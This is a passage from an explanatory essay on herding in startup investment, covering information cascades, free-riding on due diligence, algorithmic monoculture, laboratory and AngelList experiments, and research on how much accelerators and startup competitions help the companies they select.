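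The pattern might arise only because exciting new technologies attract money and are also risky. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf isolated the part of the rise in venture investing that was predicted by how much leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions, but limited partners often treat buyout and venture funds as one category and increase both together. The pattern held for this part of the rise. It also held when they compared the same investors at different times, and was particularly strong for the most experienced investors.

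Other studies support the same conclusion. Howell, Nanda and Lerner examined patents from 1976 to 2019 and found that in recessions early-stage venture-backed startups produce patents that are less original, less cited and less connected to basic science. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, review research on how booms change which companies funds choose, regardless of the opportunities available. Nanda is an author of all these studies, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets investors still back everything they would have backed otherwise and add more radical projects.

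So unusual ideas might not raise money at all without booms that look like herding. But the evidence compares hot years with cold ones, so it doesn't show whether the fortieth fund to back a claims-handling agent during a boom adds anything new. Many software startups also file few patents, so a patent-based measure may fit AI agents less well than it fits chips or drugs.

### Who pays for the check

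Ten investors each plan to put $200,000 into a startup. A full check of the company costs $30,000 and has a 5% chance of exposing it as worthless. An investor who pays for the check alone saves an average of $10,000 (5% of $200,000), for a net loss of $20,000. All ten therefore skip it, even though one shared check would save the group an average of $100,000 (5% of $2 million) for the same $30,000.

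The cascade model also had investors who did no research, but for a different reason. Boris skipped it because no result would have changed his mind. Here nobody pays for research because of the free-rider problem, even though a bad result would change everybody's mind.

Splitting the bill would cost each of the ten investors $3,000 and save each $10,000, but someone would have to organize it within days, among people who may never have met. Each would also rather let the other nine pay and then see whether they sign.

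At these prices, an investor with more than $600,000 in the round gains from checking even if no one shares the cost. Cormorant's lead put in $2.5 million and would save $125,000 on average by checking, while the dozen smaller investors put in about $125,000 each and would each save around $6,000. The smaller investors are right to leave the check to the lead, as long as the lead does it.

The lead may not check, because checking takes time and a founder with other offers can sign with someone faster. Suppose the lead expects to make $500,000 on Cormorant without a check. With a check and no risk of losing the deal, it would expect to make $595,000 after paying for the check. If there is a one in six chance that a faster fund takes the deal first, that figure falls to about $491,000, so the lead can expect to make more by signing at once. The smaller investors still see a lead and assume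 that somebody checked.

In *Due Diligence Dilemma*, Aran and Packin (2025) describe this as a collective action problem that gets worse in booms, when funds compete for deals and fear being known as slow. They argue that proxy due diligence can suit both the funds and their limited partners, who spread their money over many companies and can absorb a few frauds. Employees, customers and suppliers can't, and many of them take a well-known investor as a sign that a company is reliable. If Cormorant were worthless and would cost its customers and staff $3 million, a 5% chance of exposing it would be worth another $150,000 to them, which none of the ten investors has a reason to count.

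### One judge for everyone

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly natural conditions, they prove that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people if both relied on their own less accurate rankings. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

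The effect is easier to see with two funds choosing among three startups, only one of which will make money. The figures are illustrative and use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order. A fund working alone ranks the winner first 53% of the time, and an AI screening tool does so 55% of the time.

If both funds use the tool, the fund that chooses second has to take the tool's second choice. When the tool's first choice is wrong, its second choice is the winner 66% of the time. If both funds use their own judgment, the second fund finds the winner 69% of the time after the first fund misses. Overall, the winner gets a backer in 85.3% of cases with separate judgments and in 84.6% with the shared tool.

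Each fund uses the tool anyway. When both rely on their own judgment, each has a 42.6% chance of getting the winner. If only one fund switches to the tool, its chance rises to 44.6% and its rival's falls to 41.7%. The rival then switches too, and both end up at 42.3%.

The loss is small here and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples; it is about 4% in one of them. It also isn't inevitable. A tool that ranked the winner first 69% of the time would leave both funds better off, and the winner would get a backer 92% of the time. In another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a precise limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

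This applies imperfectly to a dominant accelerator, because two employers can't hire the same person, but forty funds can all try to invest in the same startup. A fund that finds its first choice popular therefore doesn't have to look further down the list. An accelerator also sorts companies into yes and no instead of ranking them. The main worry, that nobody takes a second look at a good company the accelerator turned away, still applies. Suppose one accelerator admits 80% of good applicants. Two independent accelerators that each admit only 60% would admit 84% between them, though they would probably let in more bad companies too. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention "budding entrepreneurs" among the valuable options that shared judgments can miss.

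Funds that ask the same AI model to score pitches are closer to the hiring example. A startup that the model underrates gets a low score at every fund, even though each fund may feel that it is using its own judgment. This is delegated judgment rather than herding in the strict sense, because the funds rely on the same model and don't respond to each other's choices. Rebel Fund's private algorithm is less worrying in this respect, as long as other funds build theirs differently. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm may be hard to notice, since decisions can be slightly worse for years without a visible crash.

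### The case for delegating

Delegation saves a lot of effort. If Cormorant's lead investor and all twelve smaller investors each paid $30,000 to check the company, they would spend $390,000 on a $4 million round, nearly a tenth of the money. If the lead did one good check and the other twelve relied on it, the group would save $360,000.

A specialized judge may also be better at picking startups. The people who choose among 23,000 applications can compare a freight-claims startup with others like it, while an angel may see only one in a lifetime. The shared tool that ranked the winner first 69% of the time did far better than two separate amateurs, and investors have good reason to follow an accelerator with a similar advantage. Copying also does little harm when few people are involved. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that when two investors decide in turn and the first acts on a private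 signal, the second has all the information there is. They add that career worries can occasionally improve decisions, because a manager who cares about looking clever may act on a private signal where a profit-seeking investor would join the crowd.

The most distinctive argument is that a few rare successes produce most of the returns. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite estimates that about half of venture-backed startups return nothing and that 85% of returns come from 10% of investments. Sequoia's $12.5 million stake in Google was worth $4 billion by 2005. In the $100 million fund from the earlier example, avoiding a worthless company saves $4 million, while missing the one winner costs $350 million. An investigation that is certain to catch one worthless company therefore isn't worth even a 2% chance of losing the winner, which costs $7 million on average. For such a fund, a quick decision based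 on someone else's verdict can be sensible.

But the same arithmetic supports independent judgment. If missing a winner is the expensive mistake, funds could lose a lot by all relying on the same accelerator's rejections. They lose little by all trusting its acceptances, since a bad pick costs each fund one small stake.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations often predict the same investments. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that cascades and reputational herding can produce identical outcomes, and Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that trading records alone can distinguish them, because the records don't show what investors believed. The explanations differ in what should make investors stop following one another.

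| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | Investors stop following after modest bad news, a higher price or a strong finding of their own. People investing their own money follow as readily as managers do. |
| Reputation | Managers follow more than people investing their own money do, and keep following at prices that deter others. The most highly regarded managers follow least. |
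| Payoff effects | Investors follow a backer with deep pockets even when it has no expertise. They do so more when a company will need several more rounds, and less when it is already profitable. |
| Free-riding | Checks become rarer as the number of investors rises and each stake shrinks. Investors with large stakes check unless they are in a race. |
| Common judge | Funds make the same choices without seeing one another's, and turn down the same winners. Funds with a different source of advice choose differently. |
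| Efficient delegation | Followers earn at least as much, after costs, as investors who do their own research. |

Researchers could separate several of these explanations by telling investors that a famous fund had chosen a startup by lottery. An investor in a cascade should lose interest, since a lottery gives no information about the startup, but one who was counting on the fund's help with the next round should not. An angel with no employer to impress should react in the same two ways, depending on the motive, but has no reputation to protect by following.

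## Experiments on following: laboratory games and real investors

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the theory of information cascades, published five years earlier, into a game. The experimenters pick one of two urns out of the players' sight. One urn holds mostly balls of one kind, and the other mostly balls of another. Each player draws a ball in private and then guesses aloud which urn it came from. Later players hear the earlier guesses but don't see the balls behind them, and everyone who guesses correctly earns money. The ball corresponds to Amara's research into Cormorant. If the first two guesses agree, the third player does best to repeat them, whatever ball she draws.

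Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made following sensible. Other researchers have since run many versions of the game. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reports that in such experiments, players who should abandon their own signal typically do so 65% to 75% of the time.

### Too little following, or too much?

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and used the data to estimate how often a player's own signal was wrong in each situation. A rational player would drop the signal once the odds against it passed 1 to 1, but the average player waited until they passed 2 to 1. Clara, who had a bad signal and two purchases ahead of her, put the odds at only 1.3 to 1 in Cormorant's favor and bought, but the average player would have declined. In Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper,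 when following was best, players earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than if they had chosen at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker calculated the odds. Suppose a situation comes up twelve times, and the player's own ball is as likely to be right as wrong. By luck, the ball may be wrong eight times. Weizsäcker's method then puts the odds at 2 to 1 against the ball and counts everyone who trusted their ball as mistaken. The experimenters had told the players the true odds for the urns and balls, so Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those instead.

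They also calculated what the original method would estimate for ideal players who understood the odds and rarely made mistakes. Such players go against their own signal 88% of the time when they should, but the method would have estimated 61%.

With the corrected odds, players followed others 60% of the time when they should have, not 44%, across 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They still needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they were as likely to follow as not, so Clara would probably still have declined. But their mistakes cost them little, and they earned 87% of the possible amount. The same three researchers also collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment of their own and found hardly any bias toward players' own signals. Together, these results suggest that people in these games follow others slightly too little. Like Boris's overconfidence, this would make a market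 more accurate than the 1992 model predicts.

However, the standard game is poorly suited to testing whether people follow others too much. Cavatorta and colleagues point out that following is the best choice once one guess leads by two, and no worse than the alternative when it leads by one, so a player can follow too little but never too much.

The game also leaves out the reasons for following that are unrelated to information. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the game and added a version that paid players for agreeing with the others, much as Boris's employers rewarded him for investing alongside Amara. Hung and Plott observed substantial cascades.

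### When nobody sees the refusals

Guarino and Huck helped develop the 2011 theory in which people see others' purchases but not their refusals, so cascades of purchases can form but cascades of refusal can't. With Cavatorta, they tested it on 195 people, mostly undergraduates at University College London, in groups of 3, 10 or 19.

Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each player's ball is right 70% of the time, like Amara's signal. Players see how many people before them have invested, but not their own place in line. Before the computer assigns places and balls, players choose whether to invest for every possible count and each color of ball. The computer then plays out their choices. A correct choice earns £7 if the computer picks that round for payment. Because players decide for both colors, the researchers can see directly who would ignore the ball. Researchers had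 to infer this in older experiments.

A player with a good ball who sees no investments may be first in line, in which case the zero means nothing. Or she may be late, in which case several people have probably had bad balls. If everyone who sees a zero obeys their ball, then in a group of n players her odds that the project is good are

(1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

This comes to 1.48 in a group of 3, 1.03 in a group of 10 and 1.001 in a group of 19. It is always above 1, so she should invest. Cavatorta and colleagues proved that she should invest whatever the others do. Obedient players are the worst case for her, because a zero is less discouraging if some people decline despite good balls.

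Many players declined anyway:

| | 3 players | 10 players | 19 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested on a good ball after seeing no investments (theory: 100%) | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Declined on either ball after seeing no investments (theory: 0%) | at most 29% | 51% | 54% |
| Invested on either ball once enough others had (theory: 100%) | 82% | 64% | 51% |
| Correct decisions in theory | 72% | 74% | 75% |
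| Correct decisions in practice | 66% | 61% | 63% |

A player who ignored everyone else and relied only on the ball would have been right 70% of the time. All three groups did worse than that, so these players would have done better without seeing the others' investments. The two larger groups erred mostly by passing up good projects, investing in about half of them when theory predicts more than 80%.

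Declining to invest was an expensive mistake for a player with a good ball and a zero, who faced odds of 1.4 to 1 in groups of 19 and 1.6 to 1 in groups of 10. In theory, the odds in a large group are only 1.001 to 1, so declining costs almost nothing. The actual odds were better because so many players with good balls had declined that a zero was only weak evidence against the project.

Cavatorta and colleagues also estimated how much weight players gave their own ball. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 2 treats one ball as if it were two. Earlier researchers had estimated 1.5 for Anderson and Holt's players and more than 2 for another experiment. In the groups of 19, players weighted a bad ball at about 1.9 but a good ball at only 0.3. People therefore don't always trust their own information too much. These players did so only when it gave them a reason to say no.

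Fear of losing money can't explain this, because predicting a bad project correctly paid as much as predicting a good one. The instructions asked only for predictions and didn't mention investing. Real investors may be bolder, since missing a winner costs them far more than backing a failure, and they can ask a founder why nobody has signed yet. Still, the result is a concern for a startup that has no investors yet. In theory, Cormorant could avoid a cascade of refusals by raising money without a Demo Day, because an angel couldn't tell whether she was the first person the founders had asked. But in the experiment, about half of the players in the larger groups predicted a bad project in that position, whatever their own signal.

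### Real investors and their email

AngelList, an online platform where startups raise money from angel investors, used to send investors regular emails about selected startups. In the summer of 2013, it let researchers vary what those emails contained. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) describes the result as the first experimental evidence on which features of a startup cause investors to respond. Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer, and the company ran the test to improve its emails.

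Every email gave the startup's idea, its fundraising target and the amount raised so far. It could also describe the founders' background, the startup's progress (such as revenue or users) and its current investors. AngelList normally showed each of these last three items only if it was impressive enough, so investors took a missing item as a sign that there was little to report. The experiment randomly hid some of the impressive items, but never all of them, so two investors could receive emails about the same startup that differed only in whether they named its current investors. Bernstein and colleagues saw this as a test for information cascades, since investors who rely on earlier investors should pay the most attention to those names.

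Their 2014 draft reports on 16,981 emails to 4,494 investors about 21 startups. The investors opened 8,189 of the emails and clicked through to the startup's full profile, the measure of interest, in 16.5% of those. Showing the founders' background raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, an increase of 13%. Showing progress raised it by 1.6 points and showing backers by 1.0, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

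The names of existing backers had the smallest effect, although they should have had the largest if investors chased famous backers. In the published paper, too, investors responded strongly to the team but not to progress or existing lead investors. The random design matters because startups with impressive progress tend to be attractive in other ways too. When the researchers looked only at the emails that hid nothing, progress seemed to add 3.7 points instead of 1.6. Ordinary investment records have the same problem.

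The effect differed sharply with investors' experience. Those who had never backed a startup, about 18% of the sample, clicked around 7 points more often when an email named backers. Those who had invested before didn't respond to backers. Sorting investors by AngelList's score of their past success, or by the importance of their followers, gave a similar pattern. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that experienced investors know that backers reveal little about a startup's prospects. They also allow that novices may be less sure of their own judgment of a team and so sensibly rely on outside signals. The second explanation is close to cascade theory, in which people with weak signals have the most reason to follow.

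### Which names count

The AngelList result is weaker evidence against name-chasing than it first appears. The backers estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the 2.2 points estimated for the team. The backers also varied widely. Of the 17 startups with an impressive entry for current investors, two listed Y Combinator and three listed other accelerators, while most of the rest named smaller funds or individual angels. The average effect across this mix can't show what Y Combinator's name alone would do.

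In the team item, 16 of the 19 entries listed only employers, universities or degrees, such as Google, Stanford or a doctorate in AI, and only three described something a founder had built. Selection by Google or Stanford is also a gatekeeper signal, so the investors who ignored a startup's backers may still have delegated part of their judgment to recruiters and admissions offices.

Bernstein and colleagues offer some evidence that investors treated the founders' background as more than a sign of the idea's quality. Investors who specialized in a startup's field, and could presumably judge the idea for themselves, responded to the team as strongly as other investors did. The researchers conclude that investors also care about the founders' ability to run the company. But a specialist in logistics software may know no more than anyone else about whether two particular engineers are good,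 and may still rely on a former employer's judgment of them.

In *Complementarity of Signals in Early-Stage Equity Investment Decisions*, Bapna (2019) reports a randomized field experiment that varied whether investors in technology ventures saw a certification of the product by outside experts, prominent customers, and interest from other investors. Investors who saw both the certification and the customers were 72% more likely to say they were interested in investing than those who saw none of the three signals. Those who saw both the certification and other investors' interest were 65% more likely. These are relative increases, so 65% could mean a rise from 2% to 3.3% or from 20% to 33%. Bapna concludes that investors need a signal about the product before signals about customers or other investors become valuable.

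One possible explanation is that investors have a threshold. Suppose an investor responds only when the odds on a startup are at least three times better than usual, and each signal doubles them. Neither signal is enough alone, but together they multiply the odds by four. Combining them this way is sensible if the signals are independent, but if the other investors became interested because of the certification, the investor is counting one verdict twice. The certification is a gatekeeper signal, so Bapna's investors seem to have wanted an expert's verdict before they gave much weight to the crowd.

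A famous backer can help a startup even if investors learn nothing from the name. In Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues' *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, AngelList's job site told randomly chosen job seekers that a startup had a top-tier investor or had recently raised money. News of the investor attracted significantly more interest from job seekers, especially in younger startups, while news of the funding had no effect. An angel might therefore reasonably prefer a startup with a famous backer because it will find staff more easily. This payoff effect would exist even if the famous fund had chosen the startup by lottery.

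### From a click to a cheque

Clicking commits an investor to nothing, and few clicks lead to an investment. In the AngelList experiment, 15% of investors who clicked asked for an introduction to the founders within three days, and 3% had a recorded investment. Since only about half of investments get reported, the true figure may be nearer 6%. These rates imply about 1,350 clicks, 200 requests for introductions and 40 recorded investments, far too few to measure how a backer's name affects the amount a startup raises.

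Sending more emails wouldn't show how the information in them affected investment, because investors who clicked arrived at a profile containing everything the email had hidden. Both groups had therefore seen the same information before anyone invested. Bernstein and colleagues argue that if clicks turn into investments at a constant rate, the 13% increase in clicks from showing team information means 13% more investments. This assumes the extra people who clicked were as likely to invest as the others, but someone drawn in by the word "Stanford" may be less serious than someone who liked the idea. A reply to an email is also a weak sign of intent to invest, because an investor may take a call to learn about a market or to keep an option open.

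The AngelList investors also differed from those who fund AI startups at Demo Day. They were generally investing their own money and had no limited partners to impress, so the experiment can't show whether investors follow others to protect their reputations. The median startup in the experiment proposed a valuation of $5 million, an eighth of the default valuation after Demo Day in March 2026. The AngelList investors could also leave an email until later, while an investor at Demo Day may have to decide before a round fills, with little time for independent checks.

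The experiment's most important limit is that it tested an early stage of investing. In Zimmerman (2015), *Shai Bernstein*, an article from Stanford's business school, Bernstein explains that an investor may see 1,000 business plans a year, meet 50 of the companies and invest in two, and that the study looked at the "initial filtering process". A backer's name could matter little at that stage but a great deal in the final decision. Someone skimming emails wants to know what a company does and who runs it. An angel about to invest $125,000 is deciding whether to pay for due diligence or assume that the lead investor has done it, and is most likely at that point to rely on a well-known lead's judgment instead of their own.

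## What selection by an accelerator tells an investor

Admission to an accelerator is often the first public verdict on a startup, and some investors have relied on it completely. Around 2011, several funds and angels offered $50,000 to $150,000 on fixed terms to every startup that accelerators such as Y Combinator (YC) and Techstars admitted, as Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) recount in *Do Accelerators Work?*

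A startup's place in an accelerator can be useful to an investor in three ways. It is evidence of the startup's quality if the accelerator is good at picking startups. The programme's money, advice and deadlines may improve the company, and the accelerator's name may lead other investors to look harder at it. An investor who buys a share gains from all three, but any talent the founders had before they applied should outlast the attention from other investors.

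### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 startups apply to an accelerator. It admits 20 and rejects another 60 after a final interview. The results below are invented.

| | Raised a seed round within a year | Had a healthy business after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 admitted | 60% | 20% |
| 60 narrowly rejected | 30% | 15% |
| All 980 rejected | 5% | 2% |

Of the startups the accelerator admitted, 60% raised money, compared with 5% of those it rejected. But 30% of the narrowly rejected startups also raised money, without the accelerator's help or its famous name. So 25 points of the 55-point gap reflect differences between the startups that existed before the final decision. Admission accounts for at most 30 points, and fewer if the final interview also picked out the better startups.

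The right-hand column matters because the seed-round figures are partly circular. If investors favor startups because of the accelerator's name, admitted startups will raise more money even if admission is no sign of quality. Here admission doubles the chance of a seed round but raises the chance of a healthy business only from 15% to 20%. Investors' attention to the name would produce that pattern, and so would coaching that improved the pitch more than the company.

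*Accelerating Equity* (Chen, Fioretti and colleagues, 2025) traced 736 graduates of 27 US accelerators from 2008 to 2011. More than 40% got venture capital right after graduating, whereas a survey of businesses founded in 2004 suggests that only about 3% of high-tech startups ever do. The gap was much smaller when Chen and colleagues compared graduates with startups of similar age that had also raised money. The 2011 graduates raised an average of $1.45 million in their first year, against $0.87 million for the others, and the 2008 graduates raised less than the others.

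### Startups on either side of the line

Start-Up Chile, a government programme in Santiago, ranks its applicants, which makes a regression discontinuity possible. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, 616 of whom took part. Three to five experts, drawn at random from a pool of about 200, scored each application, and the programme usually took about the top 100 by average score. No judge saw all the applications, so nobody could easily push a favourite above the cutoff, and startups just above it should resemble those just below.

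The programme didn't follow the ranking exactly, because some startups turned down their places and officials preferred younger companies. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee corrected for this by dividing the cutoff's effect on later funding by its effect on participation. For example, if ranking above the cutoff raised a startup's chance of taking part by 50 percentage points and its chance of later funding by 5, taking part would have raised the chance of funding by 5 / 0.5 = 10 percentage points among the startups whose place depended on the cutoff.

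Participants got about $40,000 without giving up shares, and six months of shared office space. Near the admission cutoff, the researchers found no evidence that this package affected fundraising, size or survival. Participants did better on average than rejected applicants, but in an earlier version, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2015) attributed the difference to the selectors' skill. An investor could therefore have learned something useful from admission even though the money and office space had no measurable effect. The accelerator's name doesn't seem to have brought much attention either, since funding would then have jumped at the cutoff.

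Results were different for the smaller group admitted to the programme's entrepreneurship school. Participants could compete for a place two months into the programme, and 59 of 276 competitors got in. For competitors near an informal score cutoff, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that a place raised the chance of further funding by 21% over almost five years. It also tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average staff, from 0.9 to 1.8 employees.

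Founders in the school met staff, other founders and industry experts for only about half an hour a month. They set goals and accounted for their progress at the next meeting. The programme also advertised these startups on its website and introduced them to visitors such as Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder. In interviews, founders mentioned the prestige of selection and the contacts it gave them. Because the school combined help with attention, the study can't show how much each contributed.

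Private accelerators rarely rank applicants, so Hallen and colleagues compared startups that were admitted with startups that almost were. Three leading US accelerators gave them the names of the near misses, which some directors could find only by searching old emails. Across four cohorts from 2011 and 2012, the accelerators admitted 45 of more than 3,100 applicants and almost admitted another 217. Directors considered the two groups nearly indistinguishable.

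Hallen and colleagues estimated each startup's chance of admission from its web traffic and its founders' education and experience. They then gave more weight to startups whose admission or rejection was unlikely. An admitted startup that had a 20% chance of admission counts five times (1 / 0.2), as does a rejected one that had an 80% chance. The table shows the estimated effect of admission in each cohort, with letters in place of the accelerators' names.

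| Cohort | Still operating, or acquired | Money raised afterwards | Page views a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2012 | +26 points | +171% | +917% |
| E, 2012 | +32 points | +47% | +705% |
| X, 2012 | +35 points | +47% | +88% |
| E, 2011 | +21 points | no clear effect | −33% |

The cohorts averaged only eleven startups, so one or two popular websites could account for the largest figures. Accelerator E's results also differed greatly between consecutive years, although an investor would have seen the same name on both cohorts.

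Hallen and colleagues also tried to separate the attention an accelerator attracts from the help it gives. If an accelerator's name mainly reassured investors, it should matter least to startups that already had good evidence in their favor, such as a founder who had started companies before. Instead, the funding boost was 89% larger for teams that included such a founder. They concluded that the startups were mostly learning from the many mentors, customers and other founders they consulted. This test is weaker than it looks, because a famous accelerator and an experienced founder might each make the other more persuasive. In Bapna's experiment, investors responded to certain signals only in combination.

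### When the award is mostly a name

Startup competitions isolate the value of a credential better than accelerators do, because founders pitch for a few minutes instead of spending months in a programme. *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital* (Howell, 2017) covers 4,328 startups in 87 American competitions. In each panel, an average of 17 volunteer judges scored the entrants independently. The organizers kept the rankings secret, so outsiders could see only who had won.

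Winning a round of judging raised a startup's chance of later outside funding by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 24%. When Howell compared only the lowest-ranked winner with the highest-ranked loser, the gain was 16 points. Prize money mattered much less. An extra $10,000 added about one point, and among winners of final rounds, those who received no cash gained the most. The judges were not simply funding their own winners, since a judge or the judge's firm invested in only 0.2% of the startups they scored.

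Investors had good reason to trust the judges, whose rankings predicted later success even in competitions that never told startups where they had placed. But investors saw only who had won, not the rankings. They treated the last winner and the first loser very differently, although the judges considered them almost equal. Similarly, admission to an accelerator doesn't show an investor whether Cormorant was the accelerator's first choice or one that the partners argued about at length.

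High scores for the team were the best predictor of early success, including funding. Only scores for the technology or product predicted whether a startup would eventually be sold or go public, which about 3% did. This is a concern for early investors, who in the AngelList experiment responded most clearly to information about the team. Most types of judge predicted success about equally well, but entrepreneurs' scores did not predict it. Former entrepreneurs founded both YC and Techstars, though choosing startups for a living is different from volunteering to judge them for an afternoon.

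Howell's work on research grants suggests the opposite. *Financing Innovation* (2017) compares ranked applicants for US Department of Energy grants to small firms. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). Certification probably doesn't explain this, because the officials' rankings didn't predict how well firms would do, and the grants helped most where money was scarcest. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of the project, Howell adds that a larger second grant, which brought another official endorsement as well as more money, had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents.

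Nearly half of the judges in the competitions were investors, which may explain part of the contrast. The startups' needs probably matter too. An energy company may have to build an expensive prototype before anyone can tell whether its idea works. In the competitions, internet and software startups accounted for the benefit of winning. Most companies that build AI agents are more like those startups than like energy companies, so a respected name probably helps Cormorant more than it would help a battery maker.

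Exposure to investors can help founders even when the investors give no verdict. At Harvard Business School's startup competition, the number of venture capitalists on each judging panel varied at random. Howell and Nanda (2019), in *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, found that men who had pitched to more venture capitalists were more likely to start a venture-backed company later, while women benefited much less.

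Some accelerators also help startups attract better-connected investors. One analysis compared 668 startups from 111 US accelerators, active between 2005 and 2015, with similar startups that hadn't joined one. Graduates of several prominent programmes attracted investors with more central positions in the network of funds that invest together. Only YC's graduates were also more likely to have a prominent investor lead their rounds, and only they raised significantly more early money. The sample averages six startups per accelerator, so it could easily miss real effects at the smaller programmes. If YC's name attracts prominent lead investors, then selection by YC and a prominent lead are overlapping signals.

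### Whether the average programme helps

Most accelerators are much less famous than YC and Techstars. *Poised for growth* (Assenova and Amit, 2024) uses data on 23,364 applicants to 408 accelerators in 176 countries between 2013 and 2019. Of these, 8,580 passed the first screening and 4,020 took part. The paper compares the participants with the 4,560 that passed the screening but did not take part, using the same weighting method as Hallen and colleagues. A year after the programme, participants were more likely to have raised venture capital, had more revenue and staff, and paid higher wages.

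Their rejected startups are a less exact comparison than Hallen's. About 37% of applicants passed the first screening, whereas fewer than one in ten reached the final stages at Hallen's accelerators. The weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and interviewers notice many that go unrecorded. The programmes also differed considerably from YC. Around 40% gave no seed money and 30% held no formal pitching events. Programmes that admitted startups from a single industry did more for revenue, while those that mixed industries did more for fundraising.

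Another study covered 7,185 businesses with a social mission that applied to 383 accelerators over the same years. It paired accepted startups with rejected ones that had a similar estimated chance of acceptance, and the accepted ones raised more money, earned more and hired more people. The study adds less support than it seems to, because its dates and worldwide coverage match Assenova and Amit's so closely that the two probably share much of their data.

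Researchers disagree about which founders benefit from accelerators. According to Strategic Management Explorer, Chang and Assenova studied 6,723 startups at 281 accelerators and found that founders with more education and experience gained most. Santamaria and Breschi, in *Knowledge Complementarity between Seed Investors and Startup Founders*, argue that accelerators mainly provide business training, which does little for founders who already have a business education. Both could be right if general experience helps founders use advice but formal business courses teach the same material as the programme.

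An accelerator can also help by persuading founders to stop. Yu, in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that hadn't joined one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. Yu attributes this to founders learning more quickly how good their chances are. Hallen's cohorts had higher survival rates, but Hallen compared finalists at three leading accelerators, while Yu matched companies across a wider range of accelerators.

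Early closure benefits investors who would otherwise have paid for the next round. It does less for those who invested at Demo Day, since the startup may already have spent most of their money.

### Value added, programme by programme

The average effect of accelerators can hide large differences between them. Baek and Hegde (2026), in *Beyond Demo Day*, estimated a separate effect for each of 329 programmes, using data on about 750,000 US startups. They compared startups' results with how those startups would be expected to do without an accelerator, a method borrowed from research on schools. A teacher whose pupils get high marks may just have strong pupils, so researchers predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and family background. The teacher's value added is the average difference between the pupils' actual and predicted scores.

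Two invented programmes show how much this can change the picture:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Startups admitted | 40 | 40 |
| Raised a Series A | 10 (25%) | 20 (50%) |
| Expected to raise one without the programme | 7 (17.5%) | 22 (55%) |
| Value added | +7.5 points | −5 points |

How much an accelerator helps its startups is a poor measure of how much its name tells an investor. Suppose programme A helps its startups and programme B slightly harms its own, but B's graduates succeed twice as often because B attracts and selects much stronger companies. Founders should prefer A, but an investor who knows nothing else about two startups should still pick the one from B.

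Baek and Hegde found that most programmes have negative value added and a few produce large gains. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, a summary from the business school where both work, reports that 60% to 80% of programmes leave startups worse off than if they had not joined an accelerator. It lists distraction, lost equity and pressure to pursue short-term goals among the drawbacks. Startups that looked stronger on paper were more likely to join an accelerator, and to join one of the better ones. Graduates of the best programmes later had higher revenue, employment and valuations, and were more likely to be acquired. Those programmes also tended to make weaker startups close sooner, as Yu's explanation would predict.

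These findings can be consistent with Assenova and Amit's positive average. If seven programmes out of ten lower their startups' chances by 2 points and the other three raise them by 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.6 points, even though most of the programmes do harm.

The method assumes that startups that look alike on paper are alike. A pupil's test score last year is a good predictor of this year's score, but new startups have no comparable record. If an accelerator's interviewers recognize talent that doesn't appear in any database, the method will count their judgment as value added, so part of the top programmes' scores may reflect selection. The bias can also lower a programme's score. Some founders may join a weak accelerator because investors have already turned them down, and the method then attributes their existing problems to the programme.

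Small programmes are also hard to measure. With 20 graduates, one more success raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, so luck will move some programmes towards the top or bottom of the ranking. Baek and Hegde checked their estimates against the internal records of applicants to one large accelerator that takes no equity. This check is useful evidence for the method, but it covers only one of the 329 programmes.

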